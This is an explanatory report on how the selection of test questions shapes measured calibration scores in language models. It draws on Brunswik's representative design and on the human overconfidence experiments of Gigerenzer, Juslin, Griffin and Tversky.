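# How the Choice of Test Tasks Affects Measured Calibration in AI Models

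## Calibration scores and the tasks they are computed on

Calibration is how closely a person's or model's confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be tested the same way, because they can estimate the probability that an answer they have given is right or that they will succeed at a task they are about to attempt. Calibration matters to users because they are less likely to check a wrong answer if the model gives it with 99% confidence than with 55%.

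Researchers always compute calibration scores on a particular set of tasks, such as exam questions, trivia, puzzles written to defeat earlier models, or requests from real users. Psychologists who study human confidence found in the 1990s that the way an experimenter picks the questions can produce or remove the bias under study. How far this holds for AI models is harder to say, partly because their developers publish so little about calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases; OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did cover calibration. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often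 use question sets built to measure something else.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

In this report, confidence means the probability a person or model gives that an answer is, or will be, correct. Calibration is perfect if, for every value of p, a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

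Suppose a model gives N answers. Write pᵢ for its confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest score is overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus the proportion correct:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A negative value is underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this score, so researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) beside it. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of answers nₘ that it holds:

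ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

None of these isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

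The table scores three imaginary models that give the same five answers, three of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | right | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Answer 2 | right | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Answer 3 | right | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Answer 4 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Answer 5 | wrong | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | | 0 | 0 | +30 points |
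| ECE | | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B has a perfect ECE and is much less useful than model A. It gets there by giving the overall accuracy every time, a weakness of ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. The trick also works only on a set where 60% happens to be the right figure; on a set where the model got two answers in five, the same flat 60% would be 20 points too high. Model C has the same AUROC as model B because a constant added to every confidence leaves their order alone. (Five answers are of course far too few for a real estimate, and even on large sets ECE moves with the choice of bins.)

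### What the confidence figure refers to

A model can be asked for its confidence before or after it attempts a task. Before the attempt, it can base its estimated probability of success only on the task itself. Afterwards, it can also use its working and its answer. For example, a model might give 70% on seeing a long multiplication problem, then 20% after its working produces a last digit that cannot be right. The forecast helps a user decide whether to give the model the task, and the later judgment helps them decide whether to accept the result. The formulas above can score both, but a good score on one does not establish a good score on the other. The forecast is the more direct measure of self-knowledge, a model's ability to judge what it in particular can and cannot do, because there is no finished answer to inspect.

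Some tests ask for confidence in an answer that the model did not produce. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. One set, HaluEval, consists of ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false, so it tests fact-checking more than self-knowledge. The source of an answer also seems to affect the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report earlier work in which chat-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user.

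There is also more than one way to get a number out of a model. Stated confidence is a figure the model writes when a prompt asks for one. Token probabilities come from inside the machinery. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over its T tokens:

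p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. Researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. In this example, the result is about 0.85.

A token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so a model that reliably answers a question correctly may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Michael and colleagues found a worse problem when models reasoned step by step before answering. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C has a high probability whether or not C is correct. They still compared token probability with stated confidence on GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and found similar ECE. Stated confidence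 was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. Models also round their stated confidence. On one question set, 91.4% of the non-reasoning models' reports were multiples of 5%. Since a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, a claim about its calibration is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

It is also incomplete until it names the tasks.

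### Every score is an average over a set of tasks

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on every item. It is right on 90% of ordinary items and 30% of misleading items, where the obvious answer is wrong.

A model that states 80% confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated on one test and overconfident on another. On a test of 50 ordinary and 10 misleading items, it might get 45 and 3 right, for an accuracy of 80%, which matches its confidence. If the test instead had 30 items of each kind, the same model would get 27 and 9 right, for an accuracy of 60%, and would be 20 points overconfident.

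In general, if a set contains several kinds of task, with shares wₖ, and the model has mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ on kind k, then

overconfidence = Σ wₖ (cₖ − aₖ)

Confidence and accuracy on each kind of item depend on the model, but whoever put the test together chose the share of each kind. In the example, a share m of misleading items gives overconfidence of 60m − 10 points, so the same model can range from 10 points underconfident (no misleading items) to 50 points overconfident (only misleading items). Because all its answers fall into one bin, its ECE is the absolute value of the same quantity. The Brier score rises from 0.16 on the five-to-one set to 0.28 on the even one. AUROC stays at 0.5 here only because the confidence never varies. In general it also shifts with the mix, since it is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers drawn from the set.

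The model is at fault for giving 80% to misleading items, which it mostly gets wrong. A better model would spot them, and one that gave 90% to ordinary items and 30% to misleading ones would be calibrated on any random draw from the two kinds, whatever the proportions. The model fails to tell the two kinds apart on either test. But a calibration score is usually taken to support a different claim, in this case that the model is overconfident by 20 points, which is true on only one of the tests. A user who wants to know how far to trust an 80% needs to know which test looks more like their own questions.

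A model can't solve this problem by getting better at recognizing different kinds of items. It will still tend to miss some of the ordinary items, and a tester who finds those can build a new set from them. To be calibrated on every possible subset, a model would have to give 100% to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one, which would require knowing which answers are right.

Real models show the same pattern. In LifeEval, a question set built by Michael and colleagues, models are given a person's sex and current age, guess the person's age at death, and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US Social Security life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% with the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% with the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The models were therefore about 25 points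 overconfident on the hardest version and 11.5 points underconfident on the easiest. On a set with one of the hardest questions for every two of the easiest, their average confidence would be within one point of the average true probability.

Across all six question sets, the same models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The researchers take the 9-point gap as evidence of general overconfidence, though they also say it results partly from including items hard enough to produce it. That qualification deserves more weight than the size of the gap. On HaluEval, for instance, "accuracy" is the share of the supplied answers that are true, however much confidence the models give them. The researchers started with 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, and the share of true answers became 52.12% after they dropped the items that at least one model had not answered in a usable form.

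### Kinds of task set

A task population is the defined class of tasks that a conclusion is meant to cover, such as all the questions customers ask a company's chatbot in a year. Psychologists call it the reference class. A representative sample is drawn at random from this population. A selected sample is chosen by any other rule, such as keeping the hard items, the surprising ones, or the ones that make good examples.

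Adversarial filtering is an extreme form of selection, in which the tester keeps only the tasks that one or more reference models fail. This selection alone can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those tasks. If the tester keeps only the 200 tasks it failed and the model repeats its answers, its accuracy falls to zero while its confidence stays at 80%, which makes it 80 points overconfident. If the filter instead uses a different model whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, accuracy may not change. Real cases fall between these two, depending on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

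A synthetic task is built for testing, using a rule, a program or a model. LifeEval is synthetic. A work-like task is a test task that resembles what people use the model for, whether or not it came from real use.

People often treat "synthetic" as if it meant "unrepresentative", but either property can occur without the other. Imagine a delivery company that knows from its records what customers ask: half the questions concern lost parcels, three in ten concern customs forms, and the rest concern refunds. A program writes thousands of invented questions in those proportions, with the same rate of missing details and the same share of cases where the obvious answer is wrong. No customer sent any of them. Calibration on this set should still come close to calibration in use, provided the match covers everything that affects the model's accuracy and confidence. (That is a demanding condition,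 and a set that matches the topics but not the share of tricky cases would fail it.)

A teacher could go through twenty years of genuine exam papers and keep only the questions on which most candidates chose the same wrong option. Every question would be real, but we would learn very little from them about how a model would do on the exam. The 80%-confident model from the earlier example could be perfectly calibrated on the invented questions and 50 points overconfident on these real ones.

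Difficulty is separate again. A random sample from a hard population, unsolved research problems for instance, is both hard and representative.

### Brunswik's representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik made the general argument decades before anyone could apply it to AI. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he accused his colleagues of "double standards". They took care to sample people properly, knowing that a finding about people in general requires it, but took almost no care in sampling the situations in which they tested them, and generalised to other situations anyway.

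His examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence and character from appearance. One study had 274 judges but photographs of only 12 children, with IQs from 18 to 171. Another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In the worst case, one author cited a newspaper account of a crowd that tried and failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage, and offered it as proof that such judgments are futile in general. A larger crowd would not have helped, because there were still only two men to judge.

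Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to sample situations as carefully as researchers sample people. To test it on size perception, a recorder followed a university student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured it. This gave 174 situations, of which Brunswik analysed the 93 where the extent she was judging lay at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates correlated with true size at about .99 on a logarithmic scale, which he used because the largest extent was some 100,000 times the smallest. He acknowledged that, with such a wide range, even estimates off by a factor of three or four barely lowered the correlation.

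In the same data, the correlation between an object's true size and the size of its image on the retina depended on which objects were included. It was .70 across all 93 situations and fell to .14 across the 59 that remained when Brunswik left out objects under ten centimetres.

He also proposed reporting results with two margins of error, one for the sample of people and one for the sample of situations. In his own study of judgments from photographs, 25 judges rated 46 people on several traits, and their ratings of one trait affected their ratings of another. The standard error of this effect was .04 across judges and .09 across photographs. He suspected that proper sampling might matter more for situations than for people, because people resemble one another more than situations do.

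Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, describes Brunswik's method as a quarter-turn of the usual data table, with many situations down the side and few people, or only one, across the top. A benchmark run has the same layout, with one model and thousands of items. But Brunswik also wanted the situations to be a sample from a defined population, and using many items does not ensure that. A test of thirty thousand misleading questions would show the 80%-confident model to be 50 points overconfident, with a very small margin of error, but would not predict the model's calibration for a user who meets one such question in six.

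Brunswik admitted that his survey took an almost inordinate amount of time. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) note in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that he also conceded a deeper problem, which was that he had never precisely defined the population his situations came from. "Everything this student looks at" depends on her habits and attention, so another person's day would give a different population. Which population a test should represent is a separate question. Still, Hoffrage and Hertwig recount that he thought his sample, though not perfectly representative of life, was far more varied and representative than any laboratory design could be.

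### Realistic is not the same as representative

Brunswik said explicitly that lifelike materials are not enough, though many people have read him as asking for realism. He and a colleague had studied the impressions made by 189 schematic drawings of faces. Samuels later wanted to check the results on more natural material, and matched each of ten drawings with one photograph of a Harvard graduate who had the same facial proportions. Brunswik objected that the photographs also differed in hair colour, lines and clothing, and that with only one photograph per drawing, nobody could separate the effects of these from the effect of the proportions. A real check needed either many faces for each of the ten drawings or at least one for each of the 189.

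The terminology is also confusing. Brunswik used "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, for example between an object's height in a picture and its real distance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now commonly use the phrase for how well a study generalizes to the real world, and have confused it with representative design. *Ecological Validity, External Validity, and Mundane Realism in Hearing Science* describes a related problem in its own field, where researchers now seem to tacitly equate realism with generalizability.

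Even researchers who say they follow Brunswik have made this mistake. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies in his tradition that asked people to judge invented cases. Researchers claimed the cases were realistic in 55% of the studies, but only 7% of the studies combined the cases' features as they occur together in the world. Most used a factorial design, which pairs every value of one feature with every value of the others equally often. This removes the natural correlations between features and can produce cases that never occur. None of the studies that used this design screened out the impossible cases.

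The same review describes a contrasting experiment, in which Hammond and three colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 roads from ten features, such as lane width. The values of those features, and the correlations among them, came from highway department records and videotapes of the roads. The engineers saw the information as filmstrips, bar graphs and formulas. The bar graphs looked nothing like roads, but they preserved the combinations of features that real roads have, which most of the "realistic" cases had failed to do.

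## How the choice of questions produced overconfidence in people

By the 1980s, most psychologists who studied confidence believed that people think they know more than they do. In a typical experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes work by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people who said they were 100% sure tended to be right only 70 to 85% of the time. In case people had misunderstood percentages, the researchers also ran an experiment that asked for odds.

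When Baruch Fischhoff reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence in 1982, experimenters had tried rewards, clearer instructions, advance warnings and better response scales, and none had helped much. Researchers therefore mostly attributed overconfidence to a fault in the mind. They suggested that people might search their memory only for evidence that supports the answer they have picked, fail to notice when a question is hard, or like to think they are right.

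Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (*Probabilistic Mental Models*, 1991) looked at the questions instead. They wrote that apparently no study of confidence in knowledge had defined a population of questions and drawn a random sample from it. Experimenters used questions that were somewhat difficult and sometimes misleading, as people usually do when testing someone's limits. For example, "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good quiz question because almost everyone wrongly says New York, whereas the same question about Berlin and Rome is too easy to be worth asking.

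Others had already considered this possibility. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, credit a 1986 work by May with the point that surprising questions can create spurious overconfidence. In 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had looked at misleading questions and rejected them as the explanation. One of their questions was whether three-quarters of the world's cacao comes from Africa or South America, and only 4.8% of people answered correctly. Extreme overconfidence was far more common on such "deceptive" items, but it also occurred on the others. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought it mattered whether the questions as a set represented the things people had learned about, not whether each one was deceptive or fair. To show why, they needed a theory of how people arrive at a confidence figure.

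### How a cue becomes a confidence

Suppose someone has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. According to the theory, she first tries to answer from memory. If she remembers that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, she says Bonn with 100% confidence. Some of these answers will still be wrong, because memory sometimes fails. An earlier study of how people talk through such questions suggested that they answer only about 19% of them by direct recall.

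For the rest, she has to infer the answer. She places the two cities in a larger class she knows something about, German cities, and looks for a cue, meaning a fact about a city that tends to go with its size. One cue is whether the city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league. Others are whether it is a state capital, whether it is in the industrial Ruhr or in rural Bavaria, how many letters identify it on a licence plate, and whether she has heard of it. The class, the cues and her sense of each cue's reliability make up what Gigerenzer and colleagues call a probabilistic mental model.

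The reliability of a cue in her mind is its cue validity. For the soccer cue and two cities a and b, it is

cue validity = p(a is larger than b | a has a team and b does not)

The corresponding real-world figure is the share of all such pairs in which the city with the team is larger. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this the cue's ecological validity, though Brunswik used the term for a correlation rather than a conditional frequency. For West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, they calculated it as .91 in 1988/89.

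She tries the cues in order, starting with the most valid, and stops at the first one she can use. She can use the soccer cue only if she knows that one city has a team and the other does not. She then picks the city with the team, and her confidence equals the cue's validity, which is 91% if she has learned the right figure from experience. If no cue helps, she guesses and says 50%. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so for that pair she would move on to weaker cues, perhaps ending with the fact that Bonn was then the West German capital. The theory is meant for quick judgments like these, not for long reflection.

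A person who has learned all her cue validities correctly should be calibrated on a random sample of city pairs. She need not be calibrated on a quiz. Among the pairs where only one city has a team, 9% are exceptions, in which the city without the team is larger. She gives 91% confidence on those too, because the cue looks the same in both cases. If exceptions make up a share e of the questions that she answers with this cue, her accuracy on them is 1 − e, and

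overconfidence = 0.91 − (1 − e) = e − 0.09

If a quiz writer likes the idea of a small town with a famous team and makes such exceptions a quarter of these questions, the person answering will be 16 points overconfident. If the writer leaves the exceptions out, the same person will be 9 points underconfident, even though her knowledge of German cities hasn't changed.

### The experiments with German cities

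Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. For the representative set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. For the selected set, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zipper was invented before or after 1920. Every student answered both sets, and half started with the cities. The students rated their confidence after each answer and, after every 50 answers, estimated how many of the 50 they had got right.

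The table shows the results, along with those of a second experiment on 97 new students.

| Experiment and questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Estimated minus true score, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge (selected) | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points | −1.2 |
| First, city pairs (representative) | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points | about −9 |
| Second, general knowledge (selected) | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points | about −2 |
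| Second, city pairs (representative) | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points | about −6 |

The students showed the usual overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions. They answered just over half correctly, but their mean confidence was two in three. The overconfidence disappeared on the city questions. When the students said they were 100% sure, they were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge and 90.8% of the time on cities.

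The students' average overconfidence on the city questions was zero because they were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, and these errors cancelled out. About one in eleven of their "certain" answers on this set was still wrong. Expected calibration error for the same answers would not have been zero.

The experiment also tested two standard ways to reduce overconfidence. The researchers warned half the students that most earlier studies had found that people overestimate their knowledge. They also offered half the students 20 marks, or a bottle of French champagne, for the best performance in the group. The warning made no detectable difference to confidence. The prize raised overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points, mostly because unwarned students became more confident without getting more answers right. The instructions did not define "best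 performance", so some students may have been trying for the highest score. By comparison, the same students' overconfidence differed by almost 15 points between the two sets of questions.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether people judge their knowledge of cities better than their general knowledge. They picked out 50 city questions that matched the 50 general-knowledge questions in difficulty. The students were about as overconfident on these as they had been on general knowledge, so the subject matter was not the cause of the difference. This test could not answer the later objection that the representative city questions produced less overconfidence only because they were easier, since picking questions by difficulty changed both how the questions were selected and how hard they were.

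The second experiment used a new random draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs. The researchers also told the students, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be correct. The main result held, but less clearly. Of the 97 students, 92 were overconfident on general knowledge and 60 on the cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues say in one place that overconfidence on the cities "largely disappeared", which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that the experiments eliminated it. Overconfidence on the cities was 3.7 points, three times its standard error, among students who rated their confidence on a full scale from 0 to 100%, and 1.8 points among those who used the usual scale starting at 50%. A small remainder is compatible with the theory, since people may learn some cue validities slightly wrong and 21 cities are a small sample in Brunswik's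 sense, even though they make 210 pairs.

The Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin developed similar ideas at Uppsala at about the same time. His 1994 paper attributed overconfidence to the informal way experimenters select almanac questions (questions about facts found in an almanac). Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report that the bias on representative questions was close to zero in that study, as it was in Konstanz, at accuracies between 70% and 80%. Gigerenzer and colleagues also mention a 1991 study in which Juslin drew random samples from several subject areas and again found overall overconfidence close to zero. The variety of subjects strengthens the support for the theory, because results from the populations of German cities alone could reflect something peculiar to them.

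Juslin and colleagues expect mean confidence to be about the same on selected and representative sets, but accuracy to be lower on the selected ones. On their account, this can happen even if question writers don't intend to trick anyone. People who write questions to test knowledge tend to notice surprising and interesting facts, many of which are surprising because the usual cues suggest the wrong answer. Adversarial filtering of AI benchmarks does something similar on purpose.

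### Judging single answers and judging a score

The students' estimates of their own scores followed a different pattern from their confidence in single answers. They underestimated their scores by only about one answer in 50 on general knowledge, where their confidence in single answers was almost 14 points too high, but by about nine in 50 on the cities, where that confidence was right on average. One student guessed 28 correct answers on the first 50 city questions, when the true number was 40, and 23 on the last 50, when it was 32. On the cities, 71 of the 80 students guessed too low. On general knowledge, the group's average guess was accurate but individual guesses often were not, since 44 students guessed too low and 35 too high.

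Gigerenzer and colleagues call the gap between mean confidence and the estimated score the confidence-frequency effect. They explain it with a story about two colleagues, K and O, both expert wine tasters. K likes to give O a bottle from his cellar on the condition that O guesses where the grapes grew. O knows the cues, so he can say with some confidence that a wine comes from Portugal and not South Africa. But O also knows that K sometimes picks an atypical bottle to test him, so he expects to be right less often in the long run than his confidence in each guess suggests.

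Now suppose K buys a random sample of French reds instead of picking odd bottles, and doesn't tell O. O's confidence in each guess should match his results, but he will underestimate how many he gets right in total because he still expects odd bottles.

On this account, the students thought about cities when asked about a single answer, but when asked how many of 50 answers they had got right, they thought about how they usually do on quizzes, which tend to include awkward questions. Their estimates were therefore about right for the general-knowledge set, which was a typical quiz, but too low for the city set, which contained no deliberately awkward questions.

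The students' explanations fit this fairly well. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked what percentage of their "100% confident" answers were correct, and 67 of the 97 gave a figure below 100%. When the researchers pointed out that this contradicted the instructions, most students replied that they had been completely sure of each answer. They knew that some of those answers were wrong, but couldn't tell which ones to mark down.

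The gap could also have come from the way the students used the two scales. Confidence ran from 50 to 100% and the estimated score from 0 to 50 out of 50, so students who expected trick questions might have wanted to give a confidence below 50% but couldn't. The second experiment therefore gave half the students a full confidence scale. Of those 47 students, 22 never went below 50%, and the group went below it on only 1.1% of answers. The researchers also varied how many answers the students had to estimate a score for. If the gap came from using the two scales differently, it should have been the same for 2 answers as for 50. But it was smaller for 2 answers, falling from 18.9 to 6.9 points on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to people easily remembering how confident they were in their last two answers and using that in the estimate.

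The gap between people's confidence and their estimated scores is better supported than the claim that they estimate their scores accurately on ordinary tests. Brenner and colleagues credit May with first reporting the gap, in a study of what students knew about psychology. The students got 72% right, had a mean confidence of 81%, and estimated that they had got 63% right. The two kinds of judgment differed, as the theory predicts, but each was nine percentage points from the true score. Brenner and colleagues note that later studies found the same pattern, with very different amounts of underestimation.

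People can be overconfident even when they think in frequencies. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, 39 Stanford students read a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted how students with that profile had answered 78 questions about their habits, preferences and suitable jobs. Some predicted one person's answers and gave their confidence in each. Others estimated the percentage of people with the profile who had given each answer. The two groups' judgments were practically the same and too high, averaging 72.1% when accuracy was 59.6%.

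This result counts against the popular idea that asking for frequencies removes overconfidence. It is much weaker evidence against the theory of probabilistic mental models, which predicts a gap only when the two questions make people think about different classes of things. Here both groups were thinking about the same students. Gigerenzer and colleagues had also warned that frequency judgments can be badly calibrated, for the same reasons that confidence judgments can.

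The two camps also disagreed about whether overconfidence is an error. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. Under that definition, a single answer has no probability, so no confidence in it can violate probability theory. Brenner and colleagues reply that the experiments instructed people to use the scale so that 70% of the answers they mark 70% are correct, and that people who fail to do this are at least misusing the scale. They give the example of a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99% but wins only 75% of such cases. The client has good reason to be upset on learning this, whatever the right philosophy of probability. This reply seems decisive for anyone who has to act on someone else's confidence, but it does not settle whether the lawyer is equally overconfident about the cases ordinary clients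 bring.

### The premises and their evidence

The explanation of overconfidence on ordinary quizzes depends on three claims:

1. People have learned roughly how reliable each cue is in surroundings they know well.
2. Their confidence in an answer follows that reliability, even when the test contains an unusual number of exceptions.
3. Ordinary test questions do contain an unusual number of exceptions.

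The city questions are a fair test of the first two claims taken together. If the students had learned the wrong cue validities, or if their confidence had not followed those validities, they would probably have been over- or underconfident on a random sample. The result is good evidence that the average student was well adapted to one familiar topic, and Juslin's work extends this finding to a few more topics.

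The experiments provide no evidence about calibration on subjects people know badly. The theory allows for overconfidence there, since someone who misjudges how well cues predict the right answer will be miscalibrated even on a perfectly random sample of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues list the conditions for good adaptation as an open question. Their conclusion that "one cannot speak of a general overconfidence bias anymore" is reasonable if it means that the old quiz results do not establish such a bias, but the experiments cannot show that people are calibrated on every subject.

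Some separate evidence also suggests that confidence follows the cues more than the test. Accuracy was almost 19 points lower on the general knowledge questions than on the city questions, but mean confidence was only 4 points lower. In interviews after the second experiment, students explained their confidence by mentioning cues, for example that a city was in the Ruhr, where most cities are rather large. Nothing they said suggested that any of them had based their confidence on the score they expected.

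An older experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff weakly supports the same conclusion. They asked people to write down a reason against their chosen answer before stating their confidence. If overconfidence came from looking only for supporting evidence, this should have reduced it substantially, but the reduction was a statistically insignificant 1 or 2 points. The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts no overall change, assuming that the next cue a person thinks of is as likely to support the answer as to contradict it. Gigerenzer and colleagues made that assumption for simplicity, and many other theories could also account for a result so close to zero.

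These experiments did least to test the claim that ordinary questions over-represent exceptions. Gigerenzer and colleagues did not measure how often the usual cues fail in their 50 general-knowledge questions or in the population those questions came from, and that population is hard to define for a question about Buddha and Aristotle. The students' low accuracy is consistent with a set full of exceptions, but also with a set of hard questions that aren't misleading. The matched city questions show that choosing questions for their difficulty can produce overconfidence in people who show none on the full set. They do not show whether people who write ordinary quizzes choose questions this way.

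Brenner and colleagues raise a related objection, that nobody has a clear way to define the population of questions that makes up a meaningful area of knowledge. The objection applies even to the city questions. Brunswik's student judged the sizes of things she came across during her day, whereas the students in Konstanz judged pairs of cities from an official list, and most of them had probably never had a reason to compare Solingen with Heidelberg. In the theory, people learn cue validities from experience, so the prediction of zero overconfidence also depends on the list resembling what the students had experienced. The results suggest that the resemblance was close enough for German students and German cities. For a subject without such a list, a researcher would have to decide what the questions should represent before drawing any sample.

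## Difficulty and noise as rival explanations

The city questions in Konstanz were representative, but they were also easier than the general-knowledge questions. In the first experiment, students got 72% of the city questions right and only 53% of the others. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on sets where they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right, and underconfident on sets where they get more than that right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. (Language models showed it too, on the LifeEval questions about life expectancy.)

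In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that the hard-easy effect could explain the whole Konstanz result. If hard sets produce overconfidence and easy sets don't, how the experimenters chose the questions may not matter. Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare US states, which are as well defined a population as German cities. Juslin and colleagues report that people got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels, and that they were overconfident.

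The results for the states show that representative questions do not always remove overconfidence, but they are weaker evidence against the theory of probabilistic mental models. The theory allows for overconfidence on subjects where people have learned the cues badly, and few people have much reason to learn what correlates with voter turnout. The scale also made any other result unlikely. Because it starts at 50%, someone who gets half of a set of two-choice questions right will count as overconfident unless she says 50% every time.

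The students' overconfidence on the difficulty-matched city questions fits both accounts, because the hard questions in a representative set are mostly the ones where the usual cues fail. Suppose a student answers 100 city questions with the soccer cue, at 91% confidence, and gets 91 right. To build a subset on which she scores 50%, a researcher can keep the 9 she got wrong and 9 she got right. Her confidence on the subset is still 91%, so she is 41 points overconfident, but the subset is both harder and more misleading than the full set. To separate the two explanations, researchers need representative sets that are hard to begin with.

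### Strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky theorized that difficulty matters because people base their confidence on the strength of the evidence (how extreme it is) and pay too little attention to its weight (how reliable it is). People therefore tend to trust a glowing letter of recommendation too much when the writer barely knows the candidate, since the letter is strong evidence with little weight. They also tend to put too little trust in a small difference found in a very large sample, which is weak evidence with a lot of weight.

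Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a progress report to the US Air Force, included an early draft of the paper. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that they knew lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw some results and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. If both directions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds after h heads and t tails:

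odds that the coin favours heads = (0.6 / 0.4)^(h − t) = 1.5^(h − t)

Only the difference between heads and tails matters. A difference of five gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, whether the coin has been spun 5 times or 33 times. The students' answers depended far more on the share of heads:

| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
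| 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

Strength and weight should have had equal influence on these judgments. In the students' answers, strength had nearly six times as much.

Another experiment in the draft comes closer to the hard-easy effect. Fifty students had to decide which of two kinds of coin had produced 12 spins. In the hard version, one kind lands heads 60% of the time and the other 50%. Nine heads in 12 spins make the 60% coin 72% likely, and the students were slightly overconfident, with a median confidence of 75%. In the easy version, the other kind lands heads only 25% of the time, so the same nine heads make the 60% coin 99.8% likely. Median confidence rose only to 80%, about 20 points too low. The students seem to have made both errors because they judged how well the spins fitted the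 60% coin and hardly considered how badly they fitted the alternative.

In these experiments, probability theory gives the correct confidence for every problem, so an unlucky or misleading choice of questions cannot explain the errors. It is less clear that the same errors produce the hard-easy effect on questions about the real world. In *Decision Under Conflict*, his final report on the project, Tversky (1992) claimed that they can produce it, because people weigh the arguments for each answer without asking how reliable those arguments are.

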